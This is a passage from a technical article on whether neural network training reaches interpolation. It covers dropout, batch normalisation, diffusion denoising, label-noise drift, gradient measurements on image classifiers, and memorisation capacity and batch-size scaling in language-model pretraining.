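- A linear regression that fits the original examples also fits every blend, because its prediction for a blend is the blend of its predictions. The shared minimum survives.
- Suppose the inputs −1, 0 and 1 have the targets 0, 1 and 0. The halfway blend of the outer examples has input 0 and target 0, while the middle example has input 0 and target 1. No model can fit both.

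Exact collisions of this kind should be rare among high-dimensional images. But the network's predictions must still vary linearly between every pair of training examples, which imposes many more constraints than fitting the examples themselves. Cross-entropy also keeps the minimum loss above zero, as in label smoothing. If t is uniform and the two examples belong to different classes, even perfect predictions leave an average loss of 0.5.

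### Dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each step and scales up the rest. The same weights must then work with every selection. Suppose a model predicts w_1 + w_2 for its only example, whose target is 1. Dropout removes each of the two terms with probability ½ and doubles whatever remains. Averaged over the four cases, the loss is

½(w_1 + w_2 − 1)² + ½(w_1² + w_2²),

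so dropout acts here like weight decay with λ = 1. The minimum is at w_1 = w_2 = 1/3, with these gradients:

| Terms kept | Prediction | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| both | 4/3 | (2/3, 2/3) |
| first only | 2/3 | (−2/3, 0) |
| second only | 2/3 | (0, −2/3) |
| neither | 0 | (0, 0) |

The gradients sum to zero, but only the last one is itself zero, because no weight affects the prediction in that case. The gradient noise at the minimum is 4/9, even though the training set has a single example and the model without dropout fits it exactly.

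Making the network wider reduces this problem, but no finite width removes it. If 1,000 units contribute equally to a prediction of 1 and dropout removes half of them at random, the prediction varies by about 3% from one step to the next.

Batch normalisation subtracts the batch mean from each unit's value and divides by the batch standard deviation, so the loss on example i depends on the other examples in the batch as well as on w. The definitions of interpolation assume a fixed f_i for each example, so with batch normalisation they have to be applied to whole batches.

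Suppose three examples have inputs 1, 2 and 3, with targets equal to the inputs. The model normalises the input over the batch, multiplies it by a and adds b. With all three examples in the batch, a = 0.816 and b = 2 fit the targets exactly. In a batch of two, the smaller input becomes −1 and the larger becomes +1. The prediction for input 2 is therefore b + a when it is batched with 1, and b − a when it is batched with 3. No a and b fit every batch. The best compromise is a = 2/3 and b = 2, where the batch of 1 and 2 still has a gradient of 0.5 with respect to b.

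With batch normalisation, even exact interpolation on the full batch does not make the mini-batch gradients vanish. Larger batches help because their statistics vary less. With 128 independent examples, a unit's batch mean typically differs from its overall mean by about 9% of the standard deviation.

### Denoising objectives

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in stages. Training adds random noise to a clean image, and the network has to predict the clean image, or equivalently the noise, from the result. Many different clean images could have produced the same noisy input, so the input does not determine the target.

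Denoising breaks the condition even on a dataset with only two equally frequent values, −1 and +1. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 is added, a noisy value of 0 is equally likely to have come from either original. The best prediction under squared error is then 0, where the two possible targets give equal and opposite nonzero gradients with respect to the prediction. Averaged over all noisy values, the best possible predictor has a mean squared error of about 0.45, compared with 1 for always predicting 0.

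*Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) shows that the lowest possible loss for diffusion models is typically above zero and depends on the data and the noise settings, but not on the network's architecture. A larger network can get closer to this loss but cannot go below it, and the gradient noise remains.

Diffusion training prevents interpolation because it draws new noise every time. If each image had one fixed noise pattern, the noisy inputs would all be different and a large enough network could memorise the targets, but it would be useless for generating new images. The small noise scales that Aach and colleagues measured in diffusion training do not contradict this failure to interpolate, because a noise scale is relative to the full gradient and does not measure the gradient noise at a minimum.

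### Drift along the minima

Noise that remains at a minimum keeps SGD fluctuating, and in an over-parameterised model it can also move w along the surface of minima.

In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) add fresh random noise to the label each time SGD draws an example. Adding +δ or −δ with equal probability is the same as running ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every input twice, with targets y + δ and y − δ. No model can fit both copies, but the same parameters still minimise the full loss.

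The earlier model that predicts w_1·w_2·x, whose fits to x = 1 with target 1 form the curve w_1·w_2 = 1, makes the drift visible. Let r be the prediction minus the noisy target. One SGD step changes the weights to

w_1 − αr·w_2 and w_2 − αr·w_1.

Squaring both and subtracting cancels the cross terms and shows that the step multiplies w_1² − w_2² by exactly 1 − α²r². Without label noise, r goes to zero as training approaches the curve, so w_1² − w_2² stops changing and SGD stays at whichever point of the curve it reaches. With label noise, r² averages at least δ², so the difference keeps shrinking and w moves along the curve towards (1, 1).

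For example, in a run from (2, ½) with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the difference starts at 3.75 and typically shrinks by a factor of more than ten within 1,000 steps. Halving the step size roughly quadruples the number of steps needed. The curvature across the curve is smallest at (1, 1), so the drift leads to the flattest minimum.

The same happens on more general surfaces. Label noise shakes w back and forth across the valley of minima. Where the valley is narrower on one side, the slopes do not quite average out, which leaves a small push towards the wider side. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) prove that, as the step size α goes to zero, this push becomes a steady movement along the surface over about 1/α² steps. With label noise, the movement lowers the sum of the curvatures over all directions. Blanc and colleagues' earlier analysis covered only about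 1/α^1.6 steps, in which the parameters barely move.

Damian and colleagues also cover step sizes that do not go to zero. Label-noise SGD behaves as if it minimised the training loss plus a penalty on curvature, with a weight of αs²/m, where s² is the variance of the label noise and m the batch size. Momentum of 0.9 makes this weight ten times as large. With larger steps, the penalty also falls disproportionately on the directions of highest curvature.

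Damian and colleagues tested the prediction with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without weight decay or augmentation. They started from two networks that classified every training image correctly but generalised poorly, with test accuracies of 76% and 48%. The second had first memorised random labels. When they flipped each label with probability 0.2 during training, both networks moved to flatter minima. The first reached the test accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second came within one percentage point of it. They argue that mini-batch SGD without label noise would have stayed where it started. With cross-entropy this is only approximately true, because the gradients at the starting points are tiny but not zero.

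Blanc and colleagues saw the same contrast on a problem with a known answer, recovering a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. The training error quickly went to zero with and without label noise, but only the runs with label noise went on to recover the matrix, and this took much longer than fitting the measurements.

D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that weight decay with a large step size has a similar effect to label noise, because it keeps cross-entropy gradients from vanishing. In their Tiny-ImageNet runs, test error was lowest at an intermediate product of step size and decay, so more noise was not always better.

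The drift towards flatter minima is well established only for label noise. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, Li and colleagues find that w also moves randomly along the surface, and that the steady part of its movement lowers a different measure, the product of the nonzero curvatures. For ordinary mini-batch noise that does not vanish, there may be no fixed quantity that SGD lowers. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which SGD cycles along the minima forever.

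## Image classifiers: how close training comes

Much of the belief that large networks interpolate comes from image classification, where networks often classify every training image correctly. Interpolation requires more than perfect accuracy, which depends only on which class gets the highest probability. The training loss also depends on how high the probability of the labelled class is, and the gradients also depend on how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. Researchers ran most of the relevant experiments between 2016 and 2024, so the results don't describe current practice.

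With cross-entropy, a low loss implies a high accuracy. A network that misclassifies an image gives the labelled class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least log 2, about 0.69. If the training loss is f, at most a fraction f/0.69 of the images are misclassified. A high accuracy does not imply a low loss, however. A ten-class network can classify every image correctly with probabilities barely above 0.1, and its loss is then close to log 10, about 2.3.

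### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much a network can memorise by giving every training image a random class. They kept the step-size schedule they used for the true labels and trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or augmentation:

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
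|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 100.0% | 99.82% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100.0% | 99.34% |

The networks trained on random labels did no better than chance on new images. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The convolutional networks also fitted images of random noise.

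The CIFAR-10 networks have enough parameters by the equation count from earlier. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images and 10 outputs per image, which makes 500,000 equations, and even the smallest network has more than twice as many parameters. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and gives over a billion equations, far more than the number of parameters in the Inception v3 network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on it. The last column below shows the result of applying the log 2 argument to each network's accuracy.

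| Labels | Regularisation | Training accuracy | Loss is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18% | 0.054 |
| true | augmentation only | 92.33% | 0.053 |
| true | weight decay only | 90.60% | 0.065 |
| true | none | 99.53% | 0.003 |
| random | none | 95.20% | 0.033 |
| random | weight decay only | 87.81% | 0.084 |

A network can come close to fitting a million random labels even when equations far outnumber parameters, because class labels, unlike real-valued targets, do not require exact outputs. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues did not retune the training settings for the random labels and thought that doing so might bring the training accuracy to 100%. With the true labels, either augmentation or weight decay alone left at least 7% of the training images misclassified. Removing all regularisation gave the best fit but the worst test accuracy, 59.80%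 compared with 77.84% with all of it in use.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues also give a short proof that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any n real-valued targets on inputs with d features:

1. Choose a direction in which all n inputs have different projections, and sort the inputs by projection.
2. Give each hidden unit a threshold just below one of the projections, so that unit j responds only to input j and those after it.
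3. The n-by-n table of responses is then triangular with positive numbers on its diagonal. Such a matrix is invertible, so some set of output weights produces the targets exactly.

For CIFAR-10 with 28-by-28 colour crops, this takes about 102,000 weights for one output. The proof doesn't show whether SGD would find those weights, but the random-label experiments are evidence that it finds some weights that fit the training data.

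"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" fits small datasets exactly without SGD, by solving a linear system for the weights of a kernel regression. On the 60,000 digits of MNIST, this took under three minutes on a 24-core workstation and gave a test error of 1.2%. The squared loss is zero up to rounding error, and so is every sample gradient. Regularisation did not improve the MNIST result. On CIFAR-10, with features from a random convolutional network, it reduced the test error only from 17% to 15%. A model can therefore interpolate real images exactly with little increase in test error, at least if it is linear in its weights.

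### The interpolation threshold

Experiments on double descent show that as a model grows, its test error often falls, peaks near the size at which the model can just fit the training set, and then falls again. Researchers call that size the interpolation threshold.

Linear regression shows why the peak occurs there. Suppose there are 1,000 examples with independent Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance s². The table gives the expected training loss and the part of the expected squared test error that comes from fitting the noise, both as multiples of s². For models with more than 1,000 parameters, the table assumes the exact fit with the smallest weights.

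| Parameters | Training loss | Test error from fitted noise |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 0.05 | 9.1 |
| 990 | 0.005 | 110 |
| 1,010 | 0 | 111 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 10.1 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 1.0 |

Near the threshold, only a few weight vectors fit the data, and they are often very large. With many more parameters, many weight vectors fit, and the smallest of them disturbs predictions on new inputs much less.

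In this regression, every sample gradient vanishes when the training loss reaches zero. The evidence for deep networks is weaker, because researchers usually locate the interpolation threshold by the training error, the share of training examples that are misclassified. A peak in test error then marks where a network starts to classify every training example correctly, but the loss and the gradients may still be nonzero there.

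### How low the training loss gets

Without regularisation, the loss on small datasets approaches zero. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues report that their AlexNet and fully connected networks converged to zero loss on CIFAR-10, even with random labels. Zhou and colleagues' networks reached near-zero loss on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Weight decay leaves some loss even in a network that classifies everything correctly, and a simple case shows how much. Take a two-class ReLU network with D layers of weights and no biases or normalisation. Multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^D, so the inner product of the weights with the gradient of the output z is D·z. Suppose every image has the same margin z. With weight decay λ, the data gradient at a minimum must equal −λw, which requires

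D · z/(1 + e^z) = λ‖w‖².

With 10 layers, λ = 0.0005 and ‖w‖² = 400, the solution is z ≈ 5.6. The accuracy is 100% and the loss is about 0.0036, which most people would treat as zero. Yet each sample gradient of the data loss still has a component of length 0.01 along w. Weight decay exactly balances this component, so the weights would shrink if the sample gradients vanished.

Label smoothing raises the reported loss much more. With 1,000 classes and the common smoothing factor of 0.1, the lowest possible loss is about 1.01, compared with 0.50 for ten classes. A loss of 1.05 on ImageNet could therefore mean an almost perfect fit, while the same loss with hard labels would mean a fit far from perfect. Comparing recipes by their final training losses requires first subtracting the lowest loss each recipe allows.

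Training software usually records the loss by averaging the batch losses over a pass through the data, while the weights are still changing. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) compared this average with the loss of the weights at the end of each pass for an ImageNet classifier, and the average gave a much smoother curve. A smooth, flat loss curve can therefore hide weights that keep moving between better and worse settings.

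### Why a small loss leaves room for large gradients

The earlier bound for smooth losses grows with the smoothness constant. At a loss of 0.0001, it limits the gradient's length to 0.045 if the constant is 10, 0.45 if it is 1,000 and 14 if it is a million. A small loss therefore guarantees small gradients only if the curvature is moderate.

In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (also titled *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning*), Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) measured how fast gradients change during real training runs. They computed the gradient of the same batch before and after a step and divided the change by the length of the step. This ratio is a lower bound on the smoothness constant of the batch loss. In many runs, the ratio was between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

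The ratio also rose when the step size fell, for example towards the end of the CIFAR-10 runs. This matches earlier work on full gradient descent, in which the largest curvature tends to rise until it is about 2/α, the limit of stability for a step size of α. With that curvature, the bound on the squared gradient becomes 4f/α for a non-negative loss f. At a loss of 0.01, it allows gradient lengths of up to 0.63 for α = 0.1 and up to 6.3 for α = 0.001. Cutting the step size can therefore lower the loss while allowing larger gradients. Measurements are needed to show how close the gradients come to this bound.

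### Full gradients at the end of training

Both groups measured the norm of the full gradient during ordinary training:

| Model and data | Study | Norm of the full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Tran and colleagues | fell |
| ResNet on CIFAR-10 | Zhang, Li and colleagues | fell to about zero |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Tran and colleagues | rose |
| ResNet-101 on ImageNet | Zhang, Li and colleagues | stayed roughly constant |
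| BERT on web text | Tran and colleagues | fell with AdamW, not with SGD and momentum |
| GPT-2 on mixed text | Tran and colleagues | hardly fell |
| Transformer-XL on Wikipedia text | Zhang, Li and colleagues | did not approach zero |

In all these runs the training loss fell or levelled off as usual. Tran and colleagues trained the image classifiers with standard recipes, including weight decay and decreasing step sizes, and computed their gradients over the whole training set after every pass. For the two language models, each with more than 100 million parameters, they computed gradients over 100,000 examples every 10,000 steps.

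The squared norm of a gradient estimated from m examples exceeds the true value by V/m on average, the same term that the noise-scale measurements use. Zhang, Li and colleagues checked the size of this bias on ImageNet. Their estimate of the norm fell from 2.68 with a few hundred images to 0.70 with about 160,000, and the last three values were 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70. The drop implies a variance of a few thousand, so at 160,000 images the bias adds only about 0.02 to a squared norm of 0.49 and doesn't explain the nonzero gradient. The case is less clear for GPT-2. Tran and colleagues used 100,000 examples, so the bias keeps their estimate above a minimum that depends on the variance, which can itself change during training.

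Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested whether the step size or the length of training could explain the result. They trained ResNet-101 with constant step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for 90 passes, and with a step size of 0.01 for 300 passes. The gradient norm did not approach zero in any of these runs. Smaller steps led to larger gradients, more noise and higher curvature, the opposite of what the standard theory with fixed constants predicts.

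A simple balance explains how the loss can settle while the gradient does not. To second order, a step against a batch gradient g lowers the expected loss by α‖∇f‖² and raises it by ½α²L · E‖g‖², where L is now the curvature in the direction of the step. If the loss no longer changes on average, then

‖∇f‖² = ½αL · E‖g‖²,

with both sides averaged over the fluctuating weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues derive this relation without the factor ½ and call their argument heuristic. It holds exactly in the one-parameter regression with targets 1 and 3. With a step size of 0.1, the average squared full gradient settles at 0.053. The average squared sample gradient is 1.053, and half of 0.1 times 1.053 is again 0.053.

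Under interpolation, both sides of the balance can go to zero together. Otherwise the batch noise keeps the right side above zero, so the full gradient must stay nonzero too. With a smaller step, progress then outweighs the effect of the noise, and the loss drops. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove a version of this for the first step after a sufficiently large cut in the step size. The sudden drop in training loss after such a cut, familiar from ImageNet curves, is therefore a sign that training had not been close to interpolation.

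A step size that is too large can also keep a gradient from vanishing, so a persistent gradient is not conclusive evidence of mini-batch noise. Zhang, Li and colleagues demonstrate this by running full gradient descent, without mini-batches, on the function 100 · sin θ_1 · sin θ_2, whose smoothness constant is 100. With a step size of 0.01, it converges and the gradient goes to zero. With 0.04, twice the stability limit of 0.02, it jumps among a few points forever.

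A third possible cause is that the weights of normalised layers shrink. Multiplying each such layer's gradient norm by its weight norm would remove this effect, but neither group reports the product. Tran and colleagues found consistently larger weights and consistently smaller gradients with AdamW than with SGD, as rescaling the weights would produce.

A full gradient that stays large shows that training has not settled at any stationary point. The network may still have a minimum shared by all training samples, since Inception v3 came close to fitting ImageNet once Zhang, Bengio and colleagues removed the regularisation. A full gradient that vanishes, as on CIFAR-10, does not guarantee interpolation, because the gradients of individual samples can be nonzero and still cancel.

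Gradient norms are also a poor gauge of how well an optimiser works. Momentum often speeds up training in practice, but Kim and Yun prove in *Understanding Polyak's Momentum in Deep Learning May Require Rethinking Non-Convex Optimization* that the worst-case average gradient norm with momentum can be higher than the guaranteed norm without it, even with the best constant step size for each method.

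### How much mini-batch gradients vary

Checking whether the mini-batch gradients vanish requires measuring their variance as well as the full gradient. The average squared norm of the sample gradients equals their variance V plus the squared norm of the full gradient, so the sample gradients are small exactly when both terms are small. Weight decay does not affect V, because it adds the same vector to every gradient.

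Faghri, Duvenaud and colleagues (2020), in *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning*, froze a network at regular intervals during training, drew 10 to 50 batches of 128 images and measured how much the batch gradients differed. They report the variance per parameter, averaged over all parameters:

| Data | Network | Passes through the data | Variance during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected, three layers | about 107 | fell below 10⁻⁸ |
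| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-8, no batch normalisation | about 205 | rose, reaching 10⁻⁴ |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | about 8 | rose, staying below 10⁻⁶ |

The MNIST run also ended with a cross-entropy below 0.005. Faghri and colleagues call the final variance numerically zero and take the run as a sign that the strong growth condition holds. However, their figure of 10⁻⁸ per parameter is only an upper limit, and over the network's roughly 1.9 million parameters it adds up to about 0.02 for a batch gradient. Sample gradients have 128 times the variance of a batch gradient, which raises the limit to about 2.4. The true value may be far lower, but the limit alone does not rule out sample gradients of length 1.5.

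Summing over parameters also changes the comparison between the other two datasets. ResNet-8 has about 150,000 parameters and ResNet-18 has more than 11 million, so a variance of 10⁻⁴ per parameter in ResNet-8 gives roughly the same total as 10⁻⁶ per parameter in ResNet-18.

Faghri and colleagues therefore also divide the variance by the size of the gradient. Their written formula has the mean squared gradient in the denominator, which would keep the ratio from ever exceeding 1. Their ImageNet curve does exceed 1, so they probably divided by the square of the mean gradient. In that case, for batches of 128, a ratio of 1 corresponds to R ≈ 129, where R is the average squared sample gradient divided by the squared full gradient. On MNIST the ratio stayed well below 1 and decreased, which is better evidence for strong growth along the path than the small variance is. On CIFAR-10 it rose but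 stayed below 1, and on ImageNet it quickly passed 1.

Gradient variance rose on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most strongly after cuts in the step size, which surprised the researchers. But neither run is a fair test of an over-parameterised network at the end of training. ResNet-8 has about three parameters per image, or one for every three equations. The ImageNet run lasted eight passes through the data, whereas a standard recipe uses 90. Both runs still show that gradient variance can grow while the loss falls, so theories that assume a constant noise level throughout training do not describe them.

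The CIFAR-10 variance also fluctuated between measurements under a method that groups similar gradients. When Faghri and colleagues assigned wrong labels to 10% of the images, the fluctuations disappeared. They suspect that mislabelled images in the original data caused the fluctuations, and that adding more random labels made the network ignore those images.

Faghri and colleagues separated model size from the other factors by training hundreds of random-features models, which train only the output layer of a two-layer network. Each model had 1,000 hidden units, and they varied the number of examples. The noise-to-signal ratio was above 1 when there were fewer than about five hidden units per example, and below 1 beyond that. The variance also fell as the models became more over-parameterised, partly because their scaling of the features makes each gradient entry smaller. The scaling affects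 the noise-to-signal ratio less, because the scale cancels.

### Whether training heads for a single point

The fast convergence results require the gradients to point towards a minimiser as well as to shrink near it. Zhou and colleagues tested the direction of the gradients by taking the final weights of a run as the target and adding up, over each pass through the data, how strongly the gradients pointed towards it. On MNIST, all three of their networks met the requirement for convex losses in every pass, which corresponds to the aiming condition with θ = 1. On CIFAR-10, they met it after the first few passes. The distance to the final weights shrank from pass to pass even though the loss fluctuated.

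Tran and colleagues measured a similar ratio, the sum of the inner products ⟨∇f(w), w − w*⟩ along the run divided by the total excess loss. The target w* was the final weights of an earlier run. For a convex loss the ratio is at least 1, and a ratio between 0 and 1 weakens the usual guarantee in proportion.

- On CIFAR-10, it was above 1 with AdamW and stayed above 0.5 with SGD and momentum.
- For BERT, it was below 1 but above 0.1, which makes the guarantee up to ten times weaker.
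- For GPT-2 it was negative with both optimisers, and the ImageNet runs showed a similar lack of convexity. A negative ratio means that the gradient steps headed away from the target on balance.

The tests show that on small image datasets the path is simple enough for the theory of convex losses to be roughly right, but that on ImageNet it isn't. Neither test proves that a shared minimum exists, because a run whose weights keep growing under cross-entropy, as they did for Zhou and colleagues, also moves steadily towards wherever it stops.

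### Which image classifiers come close

Kernel regressions solved to an exact fit on MNIST and CIFAR-10 satisfy the interpolation condition. Networks with a few million parameters come close on the same datasets when they train for long enough without weight decay, dropout or strong augmentation. Their training accuracy reaches 100% or nearly 100% and their loss approaches zero, though with cross-entropy the minimum lies at infinity. Standard CIFAR-10 recipes come fairly close, since the full gradient shrinks despite weight decay, but some gradient noise remains. Aach and colleagues measured high noise scales late in their 2026 CIFAR-10 runs, which is consistent with this because a high noise scale means that the full gradient is tiny relative to the sample gradients.

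ImageNet classifiers trained with the usual recipes do not come close to interpolation. They misclassify several per cent of their training images, their full gradients do not vanish, and their loss drops each time the step size is reduced. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an unregularised ImageNet network to 99.53% training accuracy, but it is a borderline case because they did not measure its gradients.

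The small benchmarks are a good guide to a model's capacity but a poor guide to its gradients. The ability to memorise random labels carried over from 50,000 images to more than a million. However, the same ResNet-18 architecture, trained by the same group with the same two optimisers, had shrinking gradients on CIFAR-10 and growing ones on ImageNet. Success with a constant step size or a Polyak step on CIFAR-10 is therefore not enough reason to rely on it for a larger model without first checking whether that model fits its batches.

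## Language models: pretraining, repeated data and fine-tuning

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the cross-entropy averaged over all tokens. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge, general collection of text, then fine-tune it on much smaller sets of example answers or with reinforcement learning. The image classifiers that come close to interpolation have dozens of parameters per training image and train on each image many times, whereas pretraining a language model typically uses many tokens per parameter and most tokens only once.

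### Why new text keeps the loss above zero

In a single pass over the training data, every batch is new text, so SGD behaves as if it drew documents from an endless stream. Under Mishkin's definitions, interpolation then requires one parameter setting that minimises the loss on every document the stream could produce.

Suppose that after some context the possible next tokens have true probabilities q_1, q_2 and so on, and that the model has learned these probabilities exactly. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output scores is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with a 1 for the token that actually came next. This difference averages to zero, but its average squared length is

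1 − (q_1² + q_2² + …).

This quantity is zero only if the next token is certain. It is 0.5 for two equally likely tokens and 0.9 for ten. Even a perfect predictor therefore gets nonzero gradients from ordinary text, and its average loss on new text equals the entropy of the text.

Nobody knows this entropy exactly, but researchers often estimate it by fitting a curve to the losses of many runs and taking the constant that remains at unlimited size. This constant depends on the training recipe. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text and extrapolated to infinitely many parameters, which gave a held-out loss of 3.43 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Averaging the outputs of many 300-million-parameter models lowered the constant to 3.34, and retuning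 those models lowered it to 3.27. The fitted constant is therefore at best an upper estimate of the entropy.

The minimum loss on a fixed training set is much lower than on the stream. If the set consists of n different documents and the model has unlimited capacity, the model can identify a document from its opening tokens and predict the rest with certainty. The only remaining loss comes from uncertainty about which document is coming, and it equals ln n nats per document. For a million documents of 1,000 tokens each, that is 13.8 nats per document, or 0.014 per token. Interpolation still fails, strictly speaking, but conflicts between documents in the training set are far too small to explain final losses of two or three nats per token. The model would have to store the text to get near this minimum.

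### Whether the weights could store the text

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much a transformer can store. They trained small GPT-2-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contains 64 · 11 = 704 bits. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so any improvement over chance must come from memory. As the dataset grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. The models completely memorised datasets that contained fewer bits than this maximum.

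The plateau was about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 of the random sequences. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

Other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of two to four bits per parameter from the literature, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for another family of small transformers trained on random labels.

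In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 610 million parameters on 12.2 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Its best held-out loss was 2.563 nats, or 3.70 bits, per token. The model therefore left about 45 billion bits of its training text unpredicted. At 3.6 bits per parameter it could store 2.2 billion bits, so it would need about 20 times that capacity to fit the text exactly.

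The table repeats the calculation for other runs. The figures for Kim and colleagues use their fitted loss curve. The runs on Korean web text come from *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026).

| Run | Parameters | Different tokens | Held-out loss, bits per token | Bits to store per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues | 111 million | 22 billion | 4.05 | 809 |
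| Bergsma and colleagues | 610 million | 12.2 billion | 3.70 | 74 |
| Kim and colleagues | 150 million | 200 million | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 200 million | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Korean web text | 134 million | 7.4 million | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| Korean web text | 336 million | 7.4 million | 7.1 | 0.2 |

Large production models are further from interpolation than either of Bergsma and colleagues' runs. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Even if each token carried only one unpredictable bit, that model would have to store 1,875 bits per parameter to interpolate its training data.

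Both numbers in the comparison are uncertain. The held-out loss overstates what the model has to store, because a better model would predict more of the text from general patterns. For the 610-million-parameter model, the conclusion would change only if the true entropy of the text were below 3.6/20 = 0.18 bits per token. The measured capacity is a lower bound, since training may not find the weights that store the most. A 32-bit weight can hold at most 32 bits, so at 20 tokens per parameter the model cannot store all the text if its entropy is above 1.6 bits per token. At 1,875 tokens per parameter, this limit drops to 0.017 bits.

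The arithmetic proves less in the other direction. A requirement of 0.7 bits per parameter suggests that some weights fit the text, but it does not show that a few passes of training find them or how large the gradients are.

Memorising training text could still lower the 610-million-parameter model's training loss, but by at most 0.18 bits (0.12 nats) per token, even if the model used its entire capacity to do so. If the model trained only on a single document, its minimum loss on that document would be practically zero. The loss gap Δ would therefore be about 2.4 nats if 2.563 nats is close to the entropy.

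### Gradient noise and batch size during pretraining

If some gradient noise remains at the minimum, SGD with a constant step size can reach a lower loss only if the batch size m grows, so larger batches become more useful as training proceeds. In the convex theory with interpolation, the critical batch size depends only on the curvature of the sample losses, so it stays the same however low the target loss is.

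In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on the C4 web text collection to measure how the critical batch size depends on model size and data. They defined it as the batch size at which training needs 20% more data than under ideal scaling. When tokens grew in proportion to parameters, the critical batch size grew as the 0.47th power of model size, from about 750 to 2,600 sequences of 512 tokens. When they kept the amount of data fixed, a model eight times as large had a critical batch size only about 20% higher, so the growth came mostly from the data. Bergsma and colleagues also found that the critical batch size follows a power law in the number of training tokens, whatever the size of the model.

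This pattern is consistent with noise that does not vanish. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues derive a similar law for least-squares regression, with an exponent between 0 and ½ when the error from noise dominates. The pattern does not prove that the noise persists, because the ratio of noise to gradient can also rise for a long time in an interpolating model if the curvature of its loss varies widely across many directions.

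The shape of the trade-off within one run is less informative. Bergsma and colleagues fit the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss by

tokens = minimum · (1 + m/m_crit),

which means that the critical batch size m_crit doubles the data requirement. The bound of Ma and colleagues for interpolating convex losses has practically the same form. So does the older analysis by McCandlish and colleagues, which does not assume interpolation. The fit was worse for very small batches. For the 610-million-parameter model with tuned weight decay, the final loss was 2.579 with 63 sequences per batch, 2.563 with 252 and 2.891 with 8,064. In Ma and colleagues' theory, the smallest batch always makes the best use of the data.

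Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size at individual points in training. From a saved checkpoint, they started several short runs with different batch sizes and trained each on two billion tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses for smaller ones. It was near zero at the start of training and rose quickly to a plateau of about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. They then trained a model with one billion parameters, doubling the batch size as the critical value rose. This run needed 43% fewer steps than the original and reached a slightly lower loss.

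The gradient noise scale takes less compute to estimate than these measurements, but it is a poor substitute for them. Its link to the critical batch size assumes plain SGD and equal curvature in all directions, while language models train with optimisers such as Adam on losses with very uneven curvature. Aach and colleagues found that it tends to overestimate the critical batch size for image classification and underestimate it for text and image generation. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) calls it a useful intuition, but not an exact estimator.

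The noise scale does show that a small batch's gradient is mostly noise. At the end of Aach and colleagues' language-model runs, it was between 500,000 and a million tokens. At a noise scale of a million, the noise in a batch of 32,768 tokens has about 30 times the squared length of the full gradient. With a batch of a million tokens, the two squared lengths are equal.

An October 2026 study, *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, replaces the growth conditions with a different bound on the noise. It allows the gradient variance to be as large as

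b² · ‖w − w_0‖^a + g²,

where w_0 is the starting point of training and b, g and a are constants. The fitted exponent a was 0.98 for a model with 100 million parameters, 1.38 for 600 million and 1.49 for one billion. Over the same range, the floor g² rose from 29 to 95 for batches of four sequences.

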